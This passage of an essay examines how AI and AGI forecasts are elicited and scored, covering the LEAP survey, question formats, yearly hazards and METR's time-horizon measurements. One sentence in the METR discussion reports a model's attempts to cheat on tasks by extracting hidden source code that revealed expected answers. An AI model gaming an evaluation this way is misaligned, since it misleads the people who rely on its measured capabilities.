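titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, s the probability that the panel picks "rapid" if progress is rapid, and f the probability that it picks "rapid" if progress is not. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose a milestone has a 23% chance of occurring by the deadline, and the panel answers "yes" 90% of the time if it has occurred and 20% of the time if it hasn't. The chance of a "yes" is then 36%. If the panel is 10% likely to be wrong either way, the chance is 28%. The distortion is worse for unlikely events. With the same 10% error rate, a milestone that has a 2% chance of occurring has nearly a 12% chance of a "yes", mostly because of the panel's mistakes. Panel verdicts can therefore be misleading for short deadlines,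 when the milestone is less likely to have occurred, unless false alarms are very rare.

The share of panelists who pick "rapid" is a third quantity. Suppose a forecaster puts p at 23% and expects 85% of the panel to pick "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise. LEAP penalized squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is the average share, 35%. If the penalty were for absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question.

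By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction describes the question accurately, but it cannot show how respondents understood it. The institute also defended using a panel, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score the forecasts without one. Ezra Karger of the institute added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not overturn them.

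titotal's remedy is to ask for the forecaster's own probability, and then for the probability that the panel will choose each scenario. This separates someone who expects rapid progress from someone who thinks the panel will get it wrong. LEAP's 2026 question on AGI goes part of the way, since it asks for the probability of a majority verdict and not for a share of votes.

The dispute also showed how differently people can read a detailed description. One of the LEAP report's authors told Bouchard that some people thought the "slow" scenario had already come true. Bouchard put its chance of happening by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. These are extreme views, and a majority view could be more stable. But the question was already three and a half pages long, so more detail alone is unlikely to produce agreement.

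### Two definitions for "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report (2026), in an audit of its record, calls for each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Its own prediction "AGI 2027" breaks these rules because it leaves AGI undefined. Its deadline is also unclear, because the report published it in October 2026 as a prediction for the next twelve months. If the next edition also appears in October, the prediction will have to be graded before 2027 is over.

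The authors grade a prediction as a "partial" if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, and they advise readers to be suspicious of such grades. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to fail, so a partial would be hard to dispute. In 2026 they gave a partial to another vague forecast, that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, because people did not broadly agree on how significant the reported discoveries were.

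Lee suggests that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest, because specialists disagree on what it is and the choice of definition largely determines the answer. But a forecaster can publish two definitions and give a probability for each. The report could have used the following two, both with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

| Choice | Definition A: typical office work | Definition B: top professionals |
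|---|---|---|
| Event | AI does at least half of 500 paid, computer-based tasks from 50 occupations as well as the median professional | AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Capability or adoption | Capability; the AI need not be on sale | Capability, in a product on sale |
| One system or several | Any combination of models | One system |
| Judge | A named evaluator, using blind graders | A majority of seven named specialists, voting by 31 March 2028 |
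| Date that counts | Publication of the score | First day on sale, as the specialists determine it |
| If the measure or judge disappears | A named second evaluator runs the same tasks | Named substitutes vote |

Suppose by the end of 2027 the best models handle most routine office work but remain worse than the best lawyers and teachers. The forecast "AGI 2027" would then be right under definition A and wrong under definition B. Delays and judging errors aside, any system that meets B would also meet A, so a consistent forecaster cannot give B a higher probability than A. The gap between the two probabilities would show how much the forecast depends on the definition of "AGI".

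The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters. Lee sets "AGI 2027" beside the AI Futures Project's April 2026 medians for an Automated Coder, which ranged from mid-2028 to mid-2030, and LEAP's conditional median of 2050 for AGI. The dates span 23 years, but they are for different milestones, so nobody can tell from them how much the forecasters disagree about the pace of progress.

### Strict criteria or a judge

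Gil calls a question "ambiguous" if its criteria allow competing readings, and "misaligned" if they are clear but settle something other than what the asker wanted to know. Tighter criteria make a question less ambiguous but often more misaligned. The North Korean contract was misaligned. Its traders seem to have forecast the launch itself, which made their prices useful to others, but some of them lost money on a technicality. Had they foreseen the department's silence, their prices would have given others little information about the launch.

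A trusted judge can follow the spirit of a question when its wording fails. But forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as the event itself, and some may not bother to take part. The judge's idea of AGI may also shift over the years as people get used to more capable machines.

For a deadline a year or two away, strict criteria are usually better, provided that the body publishing the measure has no stake in it and the question names a fallback. The persuasion category disappeared within about five months of the survey's opening, so a measure controlled by a company may not last even until a short deadline. For a horizon of several decades, a panel with a written definition and a rule for replacing its members is better, because few benchmarks will last that long. The panel should vote on both whether and when the milestone occurred. Otherwise, if it takes three years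 to agree, accurate timing forecasts will look three years too early.

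## Choosing a question format

Even if Ada and Ben accept the same definition of AGI, such as LEAP's, their forecasts can be hard to compare. An interviewer at the end of 2026 could ask them for a probability, a year, a whole curve or the value of some measure. Their forecasts would look alike in some of these formats and clearly different in others, so the choice of format affects how much the interviewer learns. The figures below are calculated by spreading each person's probability evenly between the dates for which they gave one.

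### Questions with a deadline

A single dated binary question yields one point on the cumulative curve F. Both forecasters give 40% to "Will AGI exist by the end of 2040?" The question can resolve "yes" as soon as AGI arrives, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline.

The deadline also determines what the answer mostly measures. If the deadline is 2100, the answer is p for that horizon (100% for Ada, 40% for Ben) and doesn't reflect timing. If it is 2030, the answer depends on both whether and when, which are hard to separate. Ada's 5% looks like deep scepticism about AGI, although she is certain that it will arrive this century. Readers who take a low probability for a near deadline as doubt about the milestone itself will often conclude the opposite of what the forecaster believes.

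A date ladder is a set of questions that differ only in their deadlines. Ada's answers rise from 5% for 2030 to 100% for 2100, while Ben's stay at 40% from 2040 on. The difference between two neighbouring answers is the probability that AGI arrives between those deadlines, so Ben's answers imply no chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2100. The last answer is p for that horizon. The first question resolves by the end of 2030, seventy years before the last.

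The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a ladder of dates to ask when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. More than half of the probability therefore falls between 2050 and 2100, and about a quarter is left for "later" or "never".

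The tournament's question on "advanced AI" asked for years instead. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. It is much harder to tell from those numbers how much they doubted that advanced AI would ever arrive. Anyone who saw more than a 5% chance that it never would could not give an accurate upper year, because their cumulative probability of arrival never reaches 95%.

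### When a longer window gets the same probability

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suspected that forecasters pay too little attention to the length of the period they are asked about. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015) how Barbara Mellers tested this with questions on whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

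The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three (one point out of the remaining 60). If they had thought both periods equally dangerous, their 40% for three months would have become 64% for six. The same assumption turns the superforecasters' 15% into 28%, close to the 24% they gave. Forecasters can have good reasons to expect the danger to pass quickly, but they would need a very strong reason to expect it to fall from 40% to under 2%.

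Forecasters of AI have even given a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world economic output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. They gave a 3% chance of such a year by 2100. AI specialists gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Any such year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

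The length of the window may be only part of the explanation. One question used the words "transformative AI" and the other mentioned only economic growth, so some respondents may have imagined a different event for each. Either way, they did not check the two answers against each other.

A ladder puts those answers on neighbouring lines. The form can reject a probability that falls as the deadline moves out. It should accept 40% followed by 41%, which is consistent, but it can show the implied 2% chance that the milestone arrives between the two deadlines if it hasn't by the first, and prompt the forecaster to confirm it. Ben would confirm his flat line after 2040 because he has a reason for it, while someone who had repeated a number without thinking would probably change it. These checks may lead people to space their answers evenly just to look sensible, so it helps to ask for a sentence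 of explanation wherever the probability jumps or stops rising.

### Questions that ask for a year

In the fixed-probability format, the interviewer asks for the years by which AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Ada answers 2032, 2045 and 2080. Ben can answer only the first, with 2028. Unless the form has a "never" box, he has to invent the other two years, leave them blank or answer as though AGI were certain to arrive. Each year they name can later be treated as a deadline. For instance, Ada's 2045 is a 50% forecast that AGI will arrive by the end of 2045. Her 10% forecast, for 2032, is the first of her three that can be checked against events.

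A full date distribution gives the probability that AGI will arrive by each date up to the last one, which makes it the most detailed format for timing. With a last date of 2060 and an open upper bound, Ada places 20% beyond 2060 and Ben places 60%. The interviewer can't tell that all of Ada's 20% is for AGI arriving later and all of Ben's 60% is for it never arriving. The question settles when AGI arrives, or at the last date if it hasn't. Publishers tend to reduce the curve to its median, which discards the probability beyond the last date. Forecasters who adjust a ready-made curve may also think carefully about its peak but accept whatever tail the software supplies.

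LEAP's two-part question asks for p and G directly. For a horizon of 2100, Ada answers 100% with a median of 2045, and Ben answers 40% with a median of 2030. This format shows more quickly than any other that Ben thinks the milestone is less likely than Ada does but expects it sooner if it happens.

This format makes it hard to hold forecasters accountable. If AGI has not arrived by 2100, nobody can score the conditional dates, so a forecaster with a low p can name a very early year, as Ben does with "2030, if at all", with little risk of being proved wrong. Adding one dated question guards against this. If Ben is asked separately for the probability of AGI by 2030, he should say 24% to be consistent with his other answers. If he says 5%, he has misunderstood one of the questions.

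### A question for each year

A yearly conditional question elicits the hazard, as in "If AGI does not exist at the end of 2026, what is the chance that it arrives in 2027?" Ada says about 1% and Ben 6%. For 2041, if AGI has not arrived before then, Ada says 3% and Ben zero. Their answers, unlike a median, show that they disagree about whether another year without AGI makes its arrival in the following year more or less likely.

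The question for the coming year resolves within twelve months, sooner than any other question here about AGI itself. But an onlooker would learn almost nothing from a "no" for 2027, since both forecasters expect it. The questions for later years lapse if AGI arrives first. Small errors in the yearly probabilities also add up when someone combines them. A steady 1% a year from 2027 to 2100 gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of the century, and 2% a year gives 78%. Few people can say confidently which of those two yearly figures they believe.

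### How much the format changes the answer

So far Ada and Ben have had fixed beliefs, which each format showed more or less fully. Real respondents seem to form part of their answer while reading the question. The best evidence comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which randomly assigned each respondent to one of two formats. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years away among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

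That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's headline date between 2022 and 2023, which attracted a good deal of attention. The headline date of 2047, 24 years away, comes from giving the two formats equal weight.

Those dates depend on fitted gamma curves, but the raw answers show the same effect. In the medians Adamczewski published, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 10% chance 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, so the times for 10% and 50% were both twice as long.

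AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports this effect both in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and among non-specialists. The non-specialists were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered similar questions while AI Impacts was preparing that survey. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and had not seen the effect outside these questions about AI.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement, instead of asking for a probability, can also change their answers. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Many people seem willing to agree with a statement they consider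 less likely than not, so a poll result such as "61% of experts expect AGI within 50 years" would be weak evidence about the probabilities they assign.

### Does asking for a year presuppose that the milestone will occur?

"By what year is it 90% likely?" seems to imply that such a year exists. Respondents may therefore set aside their doubts about whether the milestone will occur and describe G, while those who answer with probabilities describe F. This would make the dates too early, which matches the direction of the observed difference. Since F = p × G, dividing the fixed-years answer by the fixed-probabilities answer should also give roughly the same p at every date, a prediction that can be tested with the published medians.

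| Years from 2023 | Median answer with fixed years | Fixed-probabilities medians, read off at the same date | p needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% | 43% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% | 65% |

The figures of 23% and 77% are rough because they come from drawing straight lines between the medians. The last two rows fit a p of 60–65%, which would make the median respondent quite doubtful that the milestone will ever be reached. The first row doesn't fit, because the format moved the 10% date by the same factor as the 50% date. Doubts about occurrence should make little difference to a 10% date, since someone whose p is 80% reaches 10% on F at only the 12.5th percentile of G.

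A milestone that few people doubt will happen is a harder test. For the automation of retail sales work, the median respondent given fixed years answered 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, and more than a quarter of that group answered 100% by 2073. For someone with those median answers, p is at least 90%, so assuming that the milestone will happen could raise the 50% for 2043 to 56% at most. But about 85% of the respondents who had to name a year for 50% named 2043 or earlier.

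Presupposition therefore explains at most part of the effect, and perhaps none of it. Some respondents typed large round numbers into the survey's year fields, which also suggests that people with strong doubts found a way to express them. A direct test would give everyone the question with fixed probabilities, but first ask a random half whether the milestone will ever be reached. If that half named much later years, the wording would be responsible for the effect.

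Neither Grace and colleagues nor AI Impacts knows which format is more accurate. The later dates don't necessarily reflect more careful thought, since people asked about a fixed year may just be avoiding high probabilities. Settling this would take many milestones that people had forecast in both formats and that have since been reached or missed. Until then, writers comparing two surveys should check that both used the same format before describing a difference as a change of opinion.

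### Eight-hour tasks, asked about in two ways

In the remaining format, forecasters estimate the value of a measure on a fixed date. No instrument measures AGI, so the interviewer has to use a measure that might track progress towards it, such as METR's time horizon. In Wave 8, LEAP asked when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours, and what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours.

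The questions are closely related. If METR never revised its results, the record could not fall, and for any date d

P(eight hours reached by d) = P(record on d is at least eight hours).

A date question covers one threshold over time, while a value question with a full spread of answers covers every threshold on a single day. The Forecasting Research Institute published only a median value, so readers can't tell from it how likely the higher thresholds are.

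| Group | Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 (median) | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success (median year) | Year eight hours would be reached if growth stayed at the rate the first column implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2027 |

The three groups gave nearly the same answers to the value question, but on the date question the superforecasters and the public were nine years apart. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the record passes eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Experts who don't expect that until 2030 must either think that each doubling will soon take more than two years or have answered the date question without thinking about the value question. The public's answers would require a far more extreme slowdown.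 Some respondents may also have doubted that AI would ever reach eight hours, which a median year doesn't show.

A constant rate of growth is an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is far easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is closer to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so this irregularity doesn't explain why the experts expected a slowdown between 1.5 and 8 hours.

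The value question showed sooner that forecasters had been too cautious. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, published before the survey closed, already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar experience with METR's 50% horizon. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

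But the 95% confidence interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the range Cotra had given for the end of the year. With an interval that wide, much of a forecaster's score on a value question comes from luck in the measurement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its set of tasks as nearly saturated two months before LEAP asked about it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and that METR doesn't measure every leading model. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

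METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

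Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the 40-hour working week, and the answers to LEAP's questions depend on it. In the spring, the longest 50% horizon was roughly eight times the longest 80% horizon (12 hours against 1.5). If 40 hours is a 50% horizon and that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is about five hours, which is above all three groups' medians for the end of 2026 but short of eight hours. If 40 hours is an 80% horizon, AI has already passed the milestone that the median expert expected in 2030. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which would also be past that milestone, but the figure is extrapolated from other benchmarks.

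When a measure grows quickly, measurement error affects a forecast of the date less than a forecast of the value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size could turn a true horizon of eight hours into a measured 3.5 or 18 hours, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would move the date on which the record passes eight hours by only a little over four months.

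Both questions concern METR's tasks, which are tidier than most paid work. Naam argues that the difference is enormous. Faisal reports his estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Someone could forecast METR's number perfectly and still be wrong about how soon AI will do a day's work in an office.

### Rodney Brooks's labels

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a format without percentages. In *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, he gave each forecast about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel one or more of three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event won't happen before it, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He labelled a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog "no earlier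 than" 2048, and a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime".

Brooks's labels separate whether a milestone will happen from when. "No earlier than 2048" is only about timing and is compatible with the milestone never happening. "By" commits Brooks to the milestone happening and to a latest date, and using both labels gives a window. "Not in my lifetime" means only that the milestone won't happen by a date Brooks specifies, though it sounds like "never".

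Brooks promised to review the list every 1 January until 2050, and his scorecard of January 2026 is the eighth such review. As the years he named go by, he marks each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, which shows the direction of his errors. A Brier score doesn't show this. His date labels also differ in how they can be proved wrong. A robot dog of the kind he described would refute "no earlier than 2048" if it appeared sooner, but nothing can confirm the prediction before 2048. A cautious forecaster could build a good record from distant "no earlier than" dates without ever predicting that anything will happen.

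The larger drawback is that the labels suit only confident people. If each label requires 90% confidence, Ada can write "no earlier than 2032, by 2080", but Ben can write only "no earlier than 2028". He can't use "by", and he is only 60% confident that AGI won't arrive before 2050, which is too little for "not in my lifetime". The labels therefore can't express his view that AGI has a real chance of arriving very soon and no chance of arriving later. Adding a probability to each label would fix this, and would turn Brooks's list into a set of dated binary questions.

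### The formats compared

| Format | What it reveals about whether | What it reveals about when | How soon it can settle | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dated binary question | p, for a horizon equal to the deadline | Almost nothing on its own | "Yes" on arrival, "no" at the deadline | Readers take a low near-term probability for doubt about the milestone |
| Date ladder | p, from the last rung | The probability for each interval | First rung at the earliest deadline | People may give nearly the same answer for short and long windows |
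| Fixed probabilities | Little, unless people can answer "never" | Up to three points on F | When the earliest named year passes | Doubters have to invent years, and dates come out earlier than with fixed years |
| Full distribution with an open end | p, as the share before the last date | The whole curve up to the last date | On arrival, or at the last date | A displayed median hides the share beyond the last date, which mixes "later" with "never" |
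| Two-part question | p, directly | G, directly | Occurrence on arrival or at the horizon; timing only if the milestone occurs | Readers quote the conditional median as if it were unconditional |
| Yearly conditional question | p, after someone combines all the years | Whether the chance rises or falls over time | Within a year, for the coming year | Small errors accumulate over decades |
| Value of a measure on a fixed date | Only whether each threshold is passed by that date | Little about later dates | Soon after the date, once someone publishes the value | Measurement error can swamp the forecast, and the measure may not track the milestone |
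| Brooks's labels | "By" asserts occurrence; "no earlier than" leaves it open | An earliest date, a latest date or both | "No earlier than" can fail at any time; "by" can succeed at any time | Without probabilities, uncertain views disappear |

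## Building a forecast from yearly chances

A forecaster who can say how likely AGI is next year, and how likely it would be in each later year if it hadn't arrived before, has already given a whole curve. Write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. The milestone is still missing after one year with probability 1 − h₁. For it to be missing after two years it must also fail to arrive in the second, which gives (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). After t years the cumulative probability is

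F(t) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ) = 1 − ∏(1 − hᵢ).

The calculation also works in reverse. If F rises from F₁ to F₂ over n years, the constant yearly chance that would produce the rise is

h = 1 − [(1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁)]^(1/n).

### Constant, falling and rising chances

| Years from now | 5% every year | 10%, halving every year | 1%, growing by a fifth every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 1% |
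| 10 | 40% | 18.7% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 18.7% | 87% |
| 40 | 87% | 18.7% | almost 100% |

If a milestone that hasn't yet been reached has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, it will arrive eventually, but more slowly than people expect if they add up the yearly chances. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is 64%, rather than the 100% they would get by adding, because each year's 5% applies only to the cases where it hasn't already arrived.

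With the halving hazard, F never reaches 19%, so a forecaster who uses it implicitly gives "never" a probability of more than 81%. In general, "never" keeps some probability if the hazards for all future years add up to a finite total (here 20%) and none of them reaches 100%. If the hazard is instead 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total grows without limit and the milestone is certain to arrive eventually, although F takes more than 500 years to reach 50%. The two forecasts are identical for the first two years. The probability that AGI *ever* arrives can therefore depend on how fast the hazard shrinks centuries from now, which nobody has evidence about. This is another reason to forecast to a fixed horizon.

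A rising hazard can represent growing investment, with more researchers and computing power making success likelier each year. In the last column, the yearly chance reaches 5% in year ten and 32% in year twenty. It would pass 100% in year 27, so its growth must slow before then. The median is year 15, compared with year 14 under a constant 5% chance. A reader who saw only the medians would think the two forecasts agreed, although the constant chance gives a 40% probability of reaching the milestone within ten years and the rising one gives 23%.

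### LEAP's forecast as yearly chances

The middle column below shows the cumulative probabilities implied by the LEAP experts' median answers. The same formula turns these into yearly chances. Between the end of 2039 and the end of 2050, for example, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls from 80% to 60%. That is a factor of 0.75 over eleven years, or 0.974 a year, so the hazard is 2.6% a year.

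| Period | F at the end of the period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2051–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2066–2099 | 80% | 2.0% |

Using the conditional dates without multiplying by 80% gives 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.5% for the first three periods, and the hazard must rise to 100% by the end of 2099.

The correct figures are remarkably flat, with no sign that the late 2020s are special, yet the inputs to AI are growing at a pace that few people expect to last. Patel's argument for "this decade or bust" was that computing power for training cannot keep growing fourfold a year much beyond 2030. New evidence of faster progress has also appeared since the experts answered in spring 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that since October 2025 the company's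 models have improved on a composite of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about 29 points a year instead of about 15. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AGI lies at some fixed level of capability, doubling the rate of progress halves the remaining wait, though it doesn't double the hazard.

An average over thirteen years could hide a short period of higher hazard. A hazard of 4% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 0.7% a year from 2031 to 2039 also gives a 20% chance over the whole period. But the hazard would then have to rise again to 2.6% a year in the 2040s, and someone who expects growth in computing power to end around 2030 would need a separate reason to expect that rise.

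The flat line probably doesn't describe any single expert's view. Suppose a third of a panel expects AGI around 2035, a third around 2060 and a third around 2090. Each expert's hazard peaks sharply, but pooling their forecasts spreads the peaks over the century. LEAP's demanding definition of AGI could also keep the yearly chance low for some years even if progress is fast. But 1.7% a year until 2039 followed by 2.6% is hard to defend as one person's forecast for a technology driven by rapidly growing inputs, and METR's findings have made it harder.

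### What waiting says about whether

Each year without AGI uses up some of the probability that a forecaster gave to its arrival, and leaves untouched the probability of "not by the horizon". By date t, a share pG of the total has gone. What remains is p(1 − G) for a later arrival within the horizon and 1 − p for none, so

P(occurs | not yet) = p(1 − G)/(1 − pG).

With LEAP's numbers, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, the chance that it arrives before 2100 is 0.8 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.2), or 75%.

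| No AGI by the end of | Chance that it arrives before 2100 | Median date, including the chance of no arrival | Years from then to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80% | about 2057 | 31 |
| 2039 | 75% | 2065 | 26 |
| 2050 | 67% | about 2082 | 32 |
| 2065 | 50% | 2099 | 34 |

Thirteen years without AGI would lower this forecaster's probability of AGI this century by only five percentage points, because most of the probability was on later dates. Ben's probability would fall much further, from 40% to 21% if there were no AGI by the end of 2030, to 6% by the end of 2035 and to zero by the end of 2040. Ada's would stay at 100% whatever happened before 2100, because someone who is certain that a milestone will occur can learn from waiting only about when it will occur.

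The formula is for a forecaster who learns only that AGI has not arrived. Real forecasters also watch what AI can do, and a decade of rapid progress without AGI might raise their estimate of p.

### "Always twenty years away"

The last column of that table barely changes. Someone who held LEAP's views for forty years, and updated them correctly, would say at the start that AGI was about thirty years away, and would still say so in 2065. Under a constant hazard, the wait never changes. With a chance of 3.4% a year, the median is twenty years away today, and if nothing has happened by next year, it will still be twenty years away. The median date therefore moves back one year every year, even though the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance stays the same.

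So decades of experts saying "twenty years" don't refute the forecast, because the milestone had only a 50% chance of arriving by the date they named. But a constant hazard also implies other probabilities, and a track record can be evidence against those.

A long enough wait without the milestone is some evidence for a lower yearly chance. The probability of going sixty years without it is 12.5% at a yearly chance of 3.4%, compared with 55% at 1%. Anyone who thought the two rates equally plausible at the beginning should therefore favour the lower one by more than four to one after sixty years. This evidence accumulates slowly, and the odds take about 120 years to reach twenty to one.

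We can test a forecaster sooner on several milestones than on one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated milestones a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. If the forecasts are right, about five should have arrived by then, and the chance that none has is about 1 in 1,000. AI milestones are rarely unrelated, because one slowdown would delay many of them, so ten misses would be weaker evidence against the forecasts than those odds imply. If the yearly chance is constant, the same forecasts also give each milestone a 16% chance of arriving within five years, which we can compare with events much earlier.

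The reasons behind the forecast can also conflict with the receding date. If someone says "twenty years" because the work is 60% done and proceeding steadily, the remaining wait must shrink as time passes. If the estimate is still twenty years a decade later, either the 60% or the steady pace was wrong.

Time passing without the milestone can only push a median later, so when a median moves earlier, the forecaster must have learned or reconsidered something else. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A forecaster whose dates move in both directions, with stated reasons, is at least responding to evidence, though the new dates may be no more accurate than the old ones.

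### Learning the hazard from past failures

Using a constant 3.4% assumes that the forecaster knows the hazard. In practice nobody does, so forecasters most often start with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any evidence, all values from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After N failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(N + 2).

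Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers commonly date the field of AI to 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI is 65/66 in that year, 66/67 in the year after if AGI has still not arrived, and so on. Multiplying these chances for the sixteen years through 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80%, because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

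Under this rule, the median wait is one year longer than the time already spent. After 64 years it is 65, which puts the median in 2085, and each further year of failure makes that date two years later. Someone who is unsure of the hazard should therefore move their median date by more than a year for each year that passes without the milestone. A forecaster who still says "twenty years" every decade either claims to know the hazard or has had good news that offsets the years of failure.

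Davidson rejects the 20% because the rule starts absurdly high. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. That high starting chance still inflates the forecast after 64 years without success. He instead chooses the first-year chance from the history of comparable projects. For one comparison he lists eleven ambitious scientific and technical efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. He settles on a central value of 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and thinks that one could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

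With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance after 64 failures is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. By the same cancelling, the chance of no AGI in the next sixteen years is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The 64 failures cut the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they cut it from 1/2 to 1/66. A sceptic who gives AGI a very low chance in the near future therefore can't base that on the failure so far, and has to argue that AGI looked extremely hard from the beginning.

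The 4% comes from counting each calendar year as one "trial". Davidson also counted trials by growth in total researchers' time and, separately, by growth in the computing power behind the largest systems. His central figure for 2036 becomes 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. When these inputs grow quickly, many trials fall within one year, so the yearly hazard rises even though the chance per trial does not. This implies that the hazard drops when the growth slows.

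Neither version gives any probability to the milestone never happening, because the yearly chances, like the 10%, 5% and 3.3% above, fall so slowly that F approaches 100%. Davidson had to add "impossible" as a separate hypothesis, with an initial weight of 10% in his central case. Combining this with the different kinds of trial, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high cases of 5% and 35% for 2100. The median forecast among LEAP's experts is now 80%.

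Most of that gap comes from evidence Davidson deliberately left out. His framework accounts for how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI, but not for how close they have come. Six more years without AGI lower his central yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in those years. He presented the result as a starting point to which others would add such evidence, so quoting it as a forecast for today would be a mistake.

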